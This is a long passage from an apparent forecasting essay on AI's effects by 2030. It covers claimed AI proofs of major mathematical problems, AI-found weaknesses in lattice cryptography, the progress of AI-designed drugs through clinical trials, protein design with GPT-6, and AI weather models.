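OpenAI announced two more results with it on 26 October. One disproves the exponential time hypothesis, which says roughly that the time needed to solve a basic type of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard, so computer scientists will have to re-examine those problems. Lean has checked this proof too. The result doesn't immediately provide fast software, because making a usable method takes much more work than showing that a faster one exists.

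The other result is half of the Yang–Mills Millennium problem. Yang–Mills theory describes the force that holds quarks together inside a proton. A full solution must show that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero (the "mass gap"). OpenAI used Lean to prove that the theory exists. A five-person panel, chosen by OpenAI and chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, accepted the proof on 9 November, but its members admitted that they didn't fully understand it.

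The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. It concerns the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood cases, all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes can be from its expected value. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the standard estimate is wrong by no more than about 1.1 million, or 0.003%.

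Hundreds of theorems depended on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. The proof immediately allowed mathematicians to drop that assumption, even though nobody can yet explain the proof.

### Faster algorithms, on paper and in practice

Four days later OpenAI released several results about algorithms, including one on matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying matrices takes up much of the computing time in training AI models and simulating physical systems. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices, and decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25.

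Andreas Maier describes how OpenAI's result was checked in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). OpenAI had published a faster method for multiplying matrices in October, and outside researchers have since proved it again. The November paper adds that no method can have an exponent lower than 9/4, and OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

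For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the exponents give these figures:

| Exponent | Steps for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 3 (school method) | 1,000 billion |
| 2.37 (best before October 2026) | about 3 billion |
| 2.25 (now proved best possible) | 1 billion |
| 2 (what many expected) | 0.1 billion |

On these figures, the new method is 1,000 times as fast as the school method and three times as fast as the previous best. But the exponent shows only how the work grows as matrices get larger. The actual number of steps is the figure in the table times a constant, which can be enormous for a complicated method.

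If the new method's constant were 1,000 times that of the school method, the two would be equally fast at n = 10,000. If it were a million times as large, the new method would be faster only for matrices with more than 100 million rows and columns. A matrix that size would take up about 80,000 terabytes. Methods with an exponent near 2.37 already have this problem, so ordinary software doesn't use them. Modern chips are also very well suited to the school method. The theorem is a major advance in understanding what computers can do, but it probably won't make AI training cheaper by 2030 unless someone finds a much simpler version.

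The same day's release included solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). One concerns linear programming, which means finding the best plan when all the limits and goals are simple sums, such as the cheapest way to supply 50 shops from 5 warehouses. Good methods already existed, but the guaranteed maximum number of arithmetic steps depended on how many digits the numbers had. For OpenAI's new algorithm, that maximum depends only on the size of the problem, such as the number of shops and warehouses.

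The possible plans form a many-dimensional solid with flat sides, and the best plan lies at one of its corners. The popular simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges. According to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, any two corners are connected by a reasonably short path of edges. OpenAI disproved the conjecture, and the proof checker Lean verified the disproof. Some solids therefore have corners so far apart that no rule for choosing the next edge can make the path short, so the new algorithm must do something other than follow edges.

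Planners may notice little difference, because the simplex method is usually fast on real problems and a better worst-case guarantee doesn't make a typical delivery plan quicker to compute.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so an AI that is good at finding algorithms can also find weaknesses. Large quantum computers would break much of the cryptography in use today, so standards bodies have been choosing replacements. Many of these use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

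HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Key strength is usually measured in bits, and each added bit doubles an attacker's work. A drop from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

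HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Their decision is strong evidence that the weakness is real. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery did a lot of good and little harm. The researcher also contributed, reminding the model in a prompt Willison quotes that "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

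On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal Claude model, with proofs checked in Lean. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) reports that three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The fourth gives a faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems with extra structure.

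The danger a new algorithm poses depends on whether its proof is correct, whether it applies to the systems in use, and what machine an attacker would need. A panel of cryptographers examined the last two questions in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026). It found that the algorithm doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and signing messages. But it expects the attack to improve, and it advised organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant systems.

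The US standards agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. At about the same time, The New York Times reported an official request that AI companies pause such research.

AI can also strengthen the case for lattice-based cryptography. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a proof that finding the point in a lattice, or grid, closest to a given point is hard even if a rough answer will do. The proof offers limited reassurance because it concerns the hardest cases, while cryptography needs problems that are hard for nearly every key.

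### Which forecasts remain open

Four of the seven Millennium problems remain wholly or partly unsolved. For Yang–Mills, the mass gap is still unproven. For the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, 陳 lists only partial results from OpenAI. Nobody has announced a solution to P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. Disproving the exponential time hypothesis didn't settle it, because a method can be faster than exponential and still be far too slow to count as quick.

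Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Williams, and the LEAP panel had been similarly cautious about the Millennium problems. Both forecasts were far too cautious, so it would be surprising if none of the remaining four problems were solved by 2030, though there is little basis for saying which. OpenAI's agents tried all four in September without success, so they are harder for AI than Navier–Stokes was.

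Official recognition of the Riemann proof will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute welcomed the proof on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), but said that its rules require broad acceptance based on understanding as well as correctness.

Another open forecast is that computers will have checked most published mathematics by 2030. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents took 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. At that pace of 625 pages a day, one such team could formalise about 7,600 papers of 30 pages in a year, and 50 teams could formalise 380,000. Individual mathematicians can also do some of the work. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that let anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model check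 their own papers.

By 2030, then, the obstacle is more likely to be money or quality than ability. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He notes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof completed a well-known list of 100 theorems to formalise. But Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues think the code probably has little lasting value. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so a formal version is useful mainly if people can build on it.

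Avigad and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a company used AI to formalise a result about packing spheres. The mathematicians already working on it found that cleaning up the code was more trouble than starting again with a lot of help from AI. They want definitions and lemmas that others can reuse, and fear that a rushed effort would waste millions of dollars and discourage people from doing the job properly. Forecasters should therefore specify whether they mean proofs that have passed a checker or a library that mathematicians use. Checked proofs look likely by 2030 if someone pays for them, but such a library is much less certain.

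### Understanding and credit

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

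The argument depends on mathematicians valuing hard problems partly for the ideas that solutions bring. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. When people wrote all the proofs, a solution nearly always came with ideas that others could learn. An AI can now produce a solution without a readable explanation, which gives people less reason to spend years on the problem and find the ideas themselves.

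Avigad and colleagues found most of the write-ups in OpenAI's October release impenetrable. Alpöge released only code because, according to Torres, written versions of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

But AI proofs can also lead to understanding. OpenAI lists five later papers by mathematicians that built on the unit-distance result, including one that disproves another well-known conjecture for the real numbers. Mathematicians also differ about what matters most. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) most values the reliability of mathematics in support of science. Formal proofs clearly increase that reliability.

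The medallists seem right that solving a problem is now weaker evidence of progress in understanding. Any lasting harm from the solutions will depend on whether mathematicians still get time, jobs and recognition for explaining them.

OpenAI partly accepted the criticism. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's October manuscripts as "raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. The experts for the exponential time hypothesis included Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the people who proposed it. The groups help explain the results, but OpenAI still chooses which problems to attack and when to publish.

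Mathematicians and AI companies also disagree about who should get credit for AI-generated proofs. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans (Quanta Magazine, *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, November 2026). OpenAI replied in *Ten advances* that naming a human author for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent its origin. OpenAI signs such papers as a company and takes responsibility for their correctness, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. OpenAI's point about honesty is fair, but a paper can disclose exactly what the AI did without calling it an author.

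Neither policy settles what is owed to people whose ideas an AI uses. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, a mathematician says she and others found very similar ideas in earlier papers that the AI hadn't credited. She would call it malpractice if a human who knew of the papers did the same.

The Navier–Stokes result caused the most serious dispute. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for nearly a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and Buckmaster said OpenAI began its effort only after hearing about their work. He asked whether the company had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained their drafts, and got no answer. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster write a paper about its result, but wouldn't accept Alpöge as a co-author because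 he worked for a competitor.

OpenAI said that it began its effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It recognised the pair's priority on a related set of equations, but couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Mathematicians with an unpublished idea now have a reason to be careful about which company's AI they discuss it with. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI.

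## Biology and medicine

A new drug has to go through trials in people, which usually take about ten years, and most drugs fail along the way. AI has shortened the work before human trials, and by late 2026 a few drugs it helped design had reached the last and largest trials. Most of the new medicines that patients get by 2030 will have already been in trials by late 2026.

### From a target to an approved drug

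Most drugs attach to a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and change what it does. A company has to choose the target, design a molecule that acts on it, test the molecule in cells and animals, and then run three phases of trials in people.

| Step | What AI does | Usual time | Share that gets through | What limits the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Searches genetic data, tissue samples and papers | Varies widely | Often unknown until phase II | Data show which proteins change in sick people, but rarely which ones cause the disease |
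| Design a molecule | Proposes molecules and predicts how they attach to the target | 2.5–4 years | Varies widely | Few reliable measurements for unusual targets |
| Test in cells and animals | Predicts which molecules will be toxic or break down too fast | Often 1–2 years | About 5% | Animals differ from people, and companies rarely publish failures |
| Phase I: is it safe? | Suggests doses | 2.3 years | About 50% | Little human data on new types of molecule |
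| Phase II: does it seem to work? | Helps choose patients and measurements | 3.6 years | About 34% | Few past trials of similar drugs |
| Phase III and approval: does it work in a large trial? | Finds trial sites and drafts documents | 4.6 years | About 52% | Past patients' records can't show what a new drug will do |

The times for the three phases are the averages LEAP gave its forecasters, and the success rates are typical for the industry. Multiplying the last three rates (0.50 × 0.34 × 0.52) gives about 9%, so roughly one in eleven drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. For Alzheimer's drugs, the rate has been about 0.4%.

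Drugs that fail in phases II and III mostly fail because they don't work well enough (56%) or aren't safe (28%). Even a molecule that attaches perfectly to its target can do nothing for the patient if the target matters little in the disease, a problem that better chemistry can't fix.

AI has made its clearest gains in designing molecules. Insilico Medicine says in Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* that it takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to choosing a molecule for trials, about one and a half to three years less than usual. Isomorphic Labs reported in February 2026 that its design software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting how small molecules attach to proteins. Both companies were describing their own products.

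Human trials have not become faster. The median time from a drug's first human trial to its approval was 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024. These figures are weak evidence of modern AI's effect, because a drug approved in 2025 typically began its trials around 2015.

### Where the first AI-discovered drugs stand

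By October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). This excludes new uses for old drugs, such as baricitinib. AI's contribution varies widely among the leading cases.

| Drug | Disease | What AI or other software did | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
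| Baricitinib | COVID-19 | AI suggested a new use for an existing drug | In use; the FDA first authorised it for COVID-19 in 2020 |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Software helped design a molecule for a known target | FDA decision due in mid-March 2027 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | AI helped engineer an antibody | Phase III began in December 2025 |
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | AI picked the target and designed the molecule | Insilico launched phase III in July 2026 |
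| Isomorphic Labs' first drugs | Cancer and immune diseases | AI designed the molecules | Still heading towards human trials in mid-November |

Zasocitinib, a daily pill from Takeda, is the closest to approval and has the best trial results. It blocks the protein TYK2, as does Sotyktu, a psoriasis drug that went on sale in 2022. Gardner (2026) reported in June, in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, that zasocitinib had beaten Sotyktu in a direct comparison. After 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). The full phase III results cover nearly 3,000 patients. More than 90% of those who responded kept the benefit through week 60 (AJMC, 2026).

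It's less clear that zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with Schrödinger software that mainly calculates the physics of how a molecule attaches to a protein, which is AI only in a loose sense. Nimbus also didn't need the software to find a target, because Sotyktu had already shown that blocking TYK2 treats psoriasis. Some people will probably still call zasocitinib the first AI drug if the FDA approves it in March.

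Rentosertib has a much better claim because AI found both the target and the molecule, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025). Its evidence is thinner, because the phase IIa trial split only 71 patients among three dosing plans and a placebo, about 18 in each group. The gain in lung capacity on the highest dose looks even larger next to the placebo group's average loss of 20.3 millilitres in 12 weeks. But a few unusual patients can shift the average a lot in groups this small, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that gets worse over years.

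Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the phase III trial of its AI-designed TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) on 7 July. The public register lists 320 patients and an estimated start date of 30 August, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026*. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company chose to skip phase IIb in China. Phase IIb is normally a larger trial that confirms the benefit and settles the dose. Skipping it saves time but makes the phase III trial more likely to fail. Proffitt's (2026) *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* reports that Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, hopes to outperform existing treatment and change the course of the disease.

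If Insilico takes 18 months to recruit patients and then follows each for a year, the trial would end around February 2029. If preparing an application then takes six months and review takes about a year, approval would come in the middle of 2030, leaving little room for delay.

Isomorphic Labs is further behind. Demis Hassabis had said that its AI-designed drugs would be in clinical trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026 (Dastin and Sophia, 2026, *Google-backed AI drug discovery startup Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*). On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding, partly to help move its first drugs "towards clinical trials". This was its second multibillion-dollar round in six months (Taylor, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*). The company clearly doesn't lack money,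 and good preclinical results may well justify the delay. But Hassabis has spoken of the end of disease within a decade or so, and his company, founded in 2021, needed more than five years to approach its first human trial.

### How many there are depends on who is counting

According to IntuitionLabs, a 2024 analysis found that AI had discovered 67 of the 6,147 drugs in human trials, or about 1%. Only 24 drugs, or 0.4%, had a target that AI had discovered. The smaller figure is the better measure of how often AI finds new causes of disease.

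The website Live in the Future gives a much larger count of more than 173 programmes in early 2026, which it credits to a blog. According to the same count, the number doubles every 18 months. At that pace, 67 programmes in early 2024 would have grown to about 169 two years later, so the two totals may be compatible. But the larger total has weak support, as does the website's figure of 15 to 20 programmes entering phase III in 2026. A breakdown by phase would need one definition applied to every drug, but the published totals use different definitions.

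Live in the Future also cites unnamed analysts who see a 60% chance that regulators will approve a fully AI-designed drug by the end of 2027. Rentosertib is very unlikely to finish phase III by then. The forecast makes more sense if zasocitinib counts as fully AI-designed, but then 60% looks too low.

LEAP's rule would probably exclude both drugs because it requires AI capabilities that appeared after 2022, and both molecules were already in human trials that year. Zasocitinib could therefore become a bestseller without adding to LEAP's measure of AI-discovered drugs.

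### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

The best-known evidence is *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a 2024 analysis by the Boston Consulting Group. It reports that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase I, compared with about half of all drugs. In phase II, about 40% succeeded, which is close to the industry's usual rate, as ProMarket explains.

The phase I figure comes from about two dozen molecules. If 21 out of 24 succeed, the rate is 88%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%. Even the low end is above one half, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Far fewer molecules had finished phase II. If four out of ten succeed, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, which is too wide a range to tell whether AI makes drugs more or less likely to help patients.

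Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes newer evidence with a better comparison. The IQVIA Institute checked which small drug companies had really used AI in a programme, and compared those programmes with others at companies of the same type and size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in phase I, well above the rate for the others. The two groups did about equally well in phase II, and too few AI drugs had finished phase III to analyse. This sample was also small, and industry-wide success rates hadn't changed.

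Roland argues that if AI merely pushed weak drugs through phase I, more drugs would fail in phase II. The phase II failure rate didn't rise, so the early gain should last through approval. With the usual success rates in later phases, raising phase I success from 50% to 75% would raise the share of drugs approved from about 9% to 13%. That would be a useful gain, though it wouldn't shorten any trial.

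The advantage in phase I also makes sense, because a molecule's safety and how long it stays in the body depend largely on its chemistry, and AI has a lot of chemical data to learn from. Whether the molecule helps patients depends much more on the target. Most of the AI programmes in the IQVIA comparison designed molecules for targets that scientists already knew, so their phase II results mostly tested targets chosen by people. The 24 drugs with AI-discovered targets will better test whether AI can identify effective targets for treating disease, and rentosertib's phase III trial will be one of the first large tests.

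### Protein design with GPT-6

The protein tests that OpenAI published in November 2026 concern a much earlier step. In the first experiment, its general-purpose model GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them. For a target called IL-7Rα, it proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and building blocks to support the fit. This was the part of the work that required the most invention. Specialised models filled in the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

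OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the proteins designed with GPT-6 in the laboratory, and 35 of them (10.9%) attached to their targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA. Because more than half of the successes came from one target, a company working on a different target may not see the same rate.

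The specialised design model RFdiffusion had a 19% success rate in its original paper. The targets and tests differed, so GPT-6.2 isn't necessarily half as good, but these results don't suggest that it is better. In a computer test of building a protein around a given fragment, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%. The OpenAI model's designs still need laboratory tests, and oaoage notes that the models may have scored well on some of the computer benchmarks by remembering answers.

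A second experiment started from antibodies that already worked. The model redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that touch their target, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound to it. For fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 redesigned versions still bound to their targets. Redesigning a working antibody is easier than designing one from nothing, but it is a large part of what antibody companies do, because they often need a version that lasts longer in the blood or is easier to manufacture.

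A protein that attaches to its target may also attach to others, which can cause side effects. It may fail to change what the target does, it may break down in the blood, or the patient's immune system may attack it. Scientists have to test for all of these problems before the first human trial. If these 35 proteins failed as often as other molecules do, about two would reach human trials, and the chance that at least one became a medicine would be about 15%.

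Doctors already have antibodies against IL-17A, VEGF-A and PD-L1, so a new protein for one of these targets would have to be better or cheaper than existing drugs. The larger benefit would come from targets that nobody has managed to hit, but these tests provide little evidence about those. The tests suggest that a small laboratory could soon design proteins by describing what it wants in ordinary language.

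### Why AI learns more slowly from biology

Testing whether a protein attaches to its target is one of the quicker checks in biology, but it still takes far longer than checking a line of Lean. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and four co-authors, 2026) describes the feedback available for learning in biology as "sparse, delayed, and noisy", unlike that from a proof checker, with each test resolving only part of the question.

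The time a laboratory takes to make and test proteins limits how often an AI can use test results to revise its designs. If each batch takes a month, the AI can revise its designs 12 times a year, even if a bigger laboratory tests 3,000 designs in each batch instead of 300.

Noise makes test results misleading. Suppose 10 designs out of 1,000 work, and a test detects 90% of the good ones but wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones. It will pass about 9 good designs and 50 bad ones, so only 15% of the apparent successes are real. An AI trained on those apparent successes will learn mostly from false positives unless someone repeats the tests. A mathematical AI doesn't have this problem because the proof checker Lean almost never passes a bad proof.

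Even a correct result can be hard to interpret. If a drug fails in mice, the target may be wrong, too little of the drug may have reached the right organ, or the disease may work differently in mice. The failure shows that something in the AI's reasoning was wrong but not which part, whereas a Lean error points to a particular line of the proof.

Several AI systems have already made findings that laboratories confirmed, but the examples are still scattered. Zitnik and her colleagues want to "close the loop", so that each result changes the next hypothesis. They propose that AI continually check its hypotheses against the accumulating results and record which hypothesis led to which experiment, while scientists choose the experiments. The record would include failures, which researchers seldom publish and from which an AI could learn a lot.

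This loop could work well by 2030 for questions that a laboratory can answer in days or weeks, such as whether a protein attaches to its target or kills a cancer cell in a dish. It will work much less well for finding out which treatments help patients, because each round requires a clinical trial, which takes much longer.

### Could AI make trials shorter?

IQVIA names patient recruitment, trial length and the gaps between trials as three things that slow drug development. The gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). They should be the easiest part to shorten, because much of that time goes on analysis, planning and paperwork, which don't depend on how quickly patients' health changes.

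**Better patient selection** could save more time. In the earlier example of a 36-month trial with 1,200 patients, suppose the drug works in only half of the patients and AI can identify them in advance. The average benefit doubles among those patients, so the trial needs only 300 of them. It recruits 25 patients a month instead of 50, because half of the volunteers no longer qualify. Recruitment takes 12 months and the whole trial takes 24, which saves one year.

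It is hard to predict who will respond to a drug before a large trial. An AI that looks for patterns in a 71-patient study will find some that are due to chance. For cancers with a known mutation, doctors already use the mutation to select patients, and AI should extend this method to more diseases. For a drug with a completely new target, however, the AI may have no data to learn from until phase II ends.

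**Surrogate measures** stand in for the outcome that patients care about. Researchers can measure lung capacity within months, for instance, while measuring survival takes years. A good surrogate could save more time than any other change, but a bad one can get a useless drug approved. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it removed protein deposits from the brain, although the evidence that it slowed the disease was disputed. Its maker discontinued it in 2024. AI can search scans and blood tests for better surrogates, but scientists must then show that drugs that improve the surrogate also improve patients' lives. That takes several completed trials, so surrogates that AI discovers now will mostly help in the 2030s.

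**Simulation** can replace some patients in the comparison group. An AI trained on records from past trials predicts how each patient would do without the new drug, and researchers adjust the results for that prediction. If the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes is r, the number of patients needed falls by a fraction r². With a correlation of 0.5, the trial of 1,200 would need 900 and finish in 30 months instead of 36. The European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind in 2022. Simulation can't replace the patients who take the drug, because past records don't show its effects. Nobody understands the human body well enough to predict those effects without a trial, and it would be surprising if anybody did by 2030.

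Regulatory change can shorten the review, but on LEAP's averages the review takes only 1.3 of the 10.5 years. Regulators save more time when they let a company skip or combine trials, as with rentosertib in China, though this leaves less evidence about safety and dose.

Regulators have welcomed AI without lowering the standard of proof. Roland reports that the FDA is using more AI in its own work, that its leaders have called AI a top priority, and that it has issued draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their drug applications. The draft covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used to discover molecules. A company can therefore design a drug however it likes but must still show that it works. Japan's regulator has created the post of Chief AI Technology Officer and published a plan for using AI in its own work.

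Together these changes could plausibly take a few years off a ten-year process, but mostly for drugs that start trials late in this decade, because a drug already in phase III has its patient numbers, measurements and schedule set.

### Which medical advances could arrive by 2030

The IQVIA Institute expects companies around the world to launch 70 to 80 new drugs a year over the next five years, after 79 in 2025. It bases this on the drugs now in late trials and on past success rates. The forecast implies that AI will not bring a surge of new medicines by 2030, which seems right. Individual advances are still possible, though some are much more likely than others. The figures below are rough judgements, not survey results.

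| Advance | What must happen by the end of 2030 | Rough chance |
|---|---|---|
| A treatment tailored to one patient, for a small number of people | Doctors repeat and extend what they have already done | 95% |
| A new use that AI found for an old drug, outside an emergency | One or two good trials | 70% |
| Approval of a drug now in trials that modern AI designed | A phase III success and a prompt review | 60% |
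| Approval of an antibody or vaccine invented after 2026 | An emergency, or trials at more than twice the usual speed | 10% |
| Proof that a treatment slows human ageing | An accepted measure of ageing, then a long trial | 1% |
| Cures for most cancers | Many separate discoveries, each with years of follow-up | Below 1% |

**Tailored treatments** already exist. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy they had designed for his mutation in about six months. AI can help choose the edit and predict unwanted ones. Treating thousands of people is much harder, because each new version needs its own manufacturing and safety checks. For treatment at that scale, regulators would have to approve the method once instead of judging every version as a new drug. Small numbers of patients will almost certainly benefit by 2030, but routine use is unlikely.

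**Repurposed drugs** are the most promising way to help larger numbers of people. Doctors already know their side effects and factories already make them, so a two-year trial that starts in 2027 could change treatment before 2030. Most of the suggested drugs will still fail against the new disease, and a company may have little reason to pay for a trial of a drug that its competitors can sell.

**Drugs already in trials** offer the best chance of a new medicine. Zasocitinib will very probably win approval, but it is excluded from the 60% estimate because modern AI played little part in it. GB-0895 and rentosertib are stronger examples of AI-driven discovery. If each has a 40% chance of approval by the end of 2030 and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one approval is 64%. Other AI-designed drugs could raise that figure, and slow trial recruitment could lower it.

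Many **new antibodies and vaccines** should be in early trials by 2030, and protein design like OpenAI's will make them easier to produce. A vaccine invented in 2027 will probably still be in trials in 2030, though an emergency like COVID-19 could bring an AI-designed vaccine into use within a year or so.

Research on **slower ageing** has produced some interesting laboratory results. OpenAI and the company Retro Biosciences used a specialised model, GPT-4b micro, to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into something like stem cells. In cells in a dish, the new proteins raised markers of this change more than 50-fold, according to oskarpearson's summary, *OpenAI and Retro Biosciences Develop AI Model That Achieves 50x Improvement*. This doesn't mean that the cells are 50 times younger, and a person with reprogrammed cells might get cancer. No regulator accepts a measure of ageing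 as a substitute for waiting to see whether people stay healthy for longer. Rentosertib came from research on ageing, but even a successful trial would show only that it treats one lung disease.

**Cures for most cancers** are the least likely of these breakthroughs, even if AI becomes as capable as Amodei expects. Cancer is a large group of diseases with different causes, and tumours often become resistant to drugs that work at first. Doctors commonly judge a treatment by how many patients are alive five years later, so one that patients first receive in 2027 can't have a five-year survival rate until 2032. AI could well find a cure for some cancers before 2030, but doctors wouldn't yet have the survival data to confirm it.

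## Materials, energy and weather

How much AI achieves in materials, energy and weather by 2030 depends largely on how long results take to test and put to use. Forecasters can check a next-day weather forecast within a day, far sooner than doctors can measure a five-year survival rate. A laboratory can make and identify a new material within days, but turning it into a battery or a solar panel takes years, and building a new kind of power plant takes longer still.

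### How an AI model learns the weather

A traditional weather model solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move. An AI weather model is a specialised model that learns from past weather instead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to weather services across Europe, trains its AI model, AIFS, roughly like this:

1. Take a record of the world's past weather. The main one, ERA5, combines old observations with a physics-based model that fills the gaps between them.
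2. Give the AI the state of the atmosphere at one time, and have it predict the state six hours later.
3. Compare the prediction with the record, and adjust the AI to reduce the error.
4. Repeat with other dates.

According to ECMWF, the version of AIFS that produces a range of possible forecasts trains for 300,000 steps on weather data from 1979 to 2022, then more briefly on more recent data. To forecast ten days ahead, the model feeds its own output back in 40 times.

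AIFS still needs a physics-based system to work out the current state of the atmosphere from satellite, balloon and ground readings. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, report that it then produces forecasts ten times faster than ECMWF's physics-based model and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

Developers can check weather forecasts every day against observations from thousands of places, and they can't choose weather that favors their model. If an AI model makes a systematic error, they can find it and test a correction on past weather almost immediately, and on new weather within weeks.

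### How good the forecasts are

ECMWF has issued forecasts from its AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based ones since February 2025. For most types of measurement, the AI forecasts have 5–15% smaller errors than the physics-based ones at ranges of up to 15 days, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. AI rain forecasts stay accurate for up to a day longer, so a four-day AI forecast can be about as good as a three-day physics-based one. The second version of AIFS, launched on 12 May 2026, also predicts waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026).

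The physics-based model is still better at some forecasts, including wind. Kocsis and Baran compared the two systems' wind forecasts for 9,246 weather stations from July to November 2025 and found the physics-based ones substantially better at every range. One likely reason is that AIFS divides the world into squares about 31 km across, compared with 9 km for the physics-based model, and wind depends a lot on nearby hills and coasts. Most of the difference disappeared when Kocsis and Baran corrected both forecasts for their usual errors, as many weather services do before publishing.

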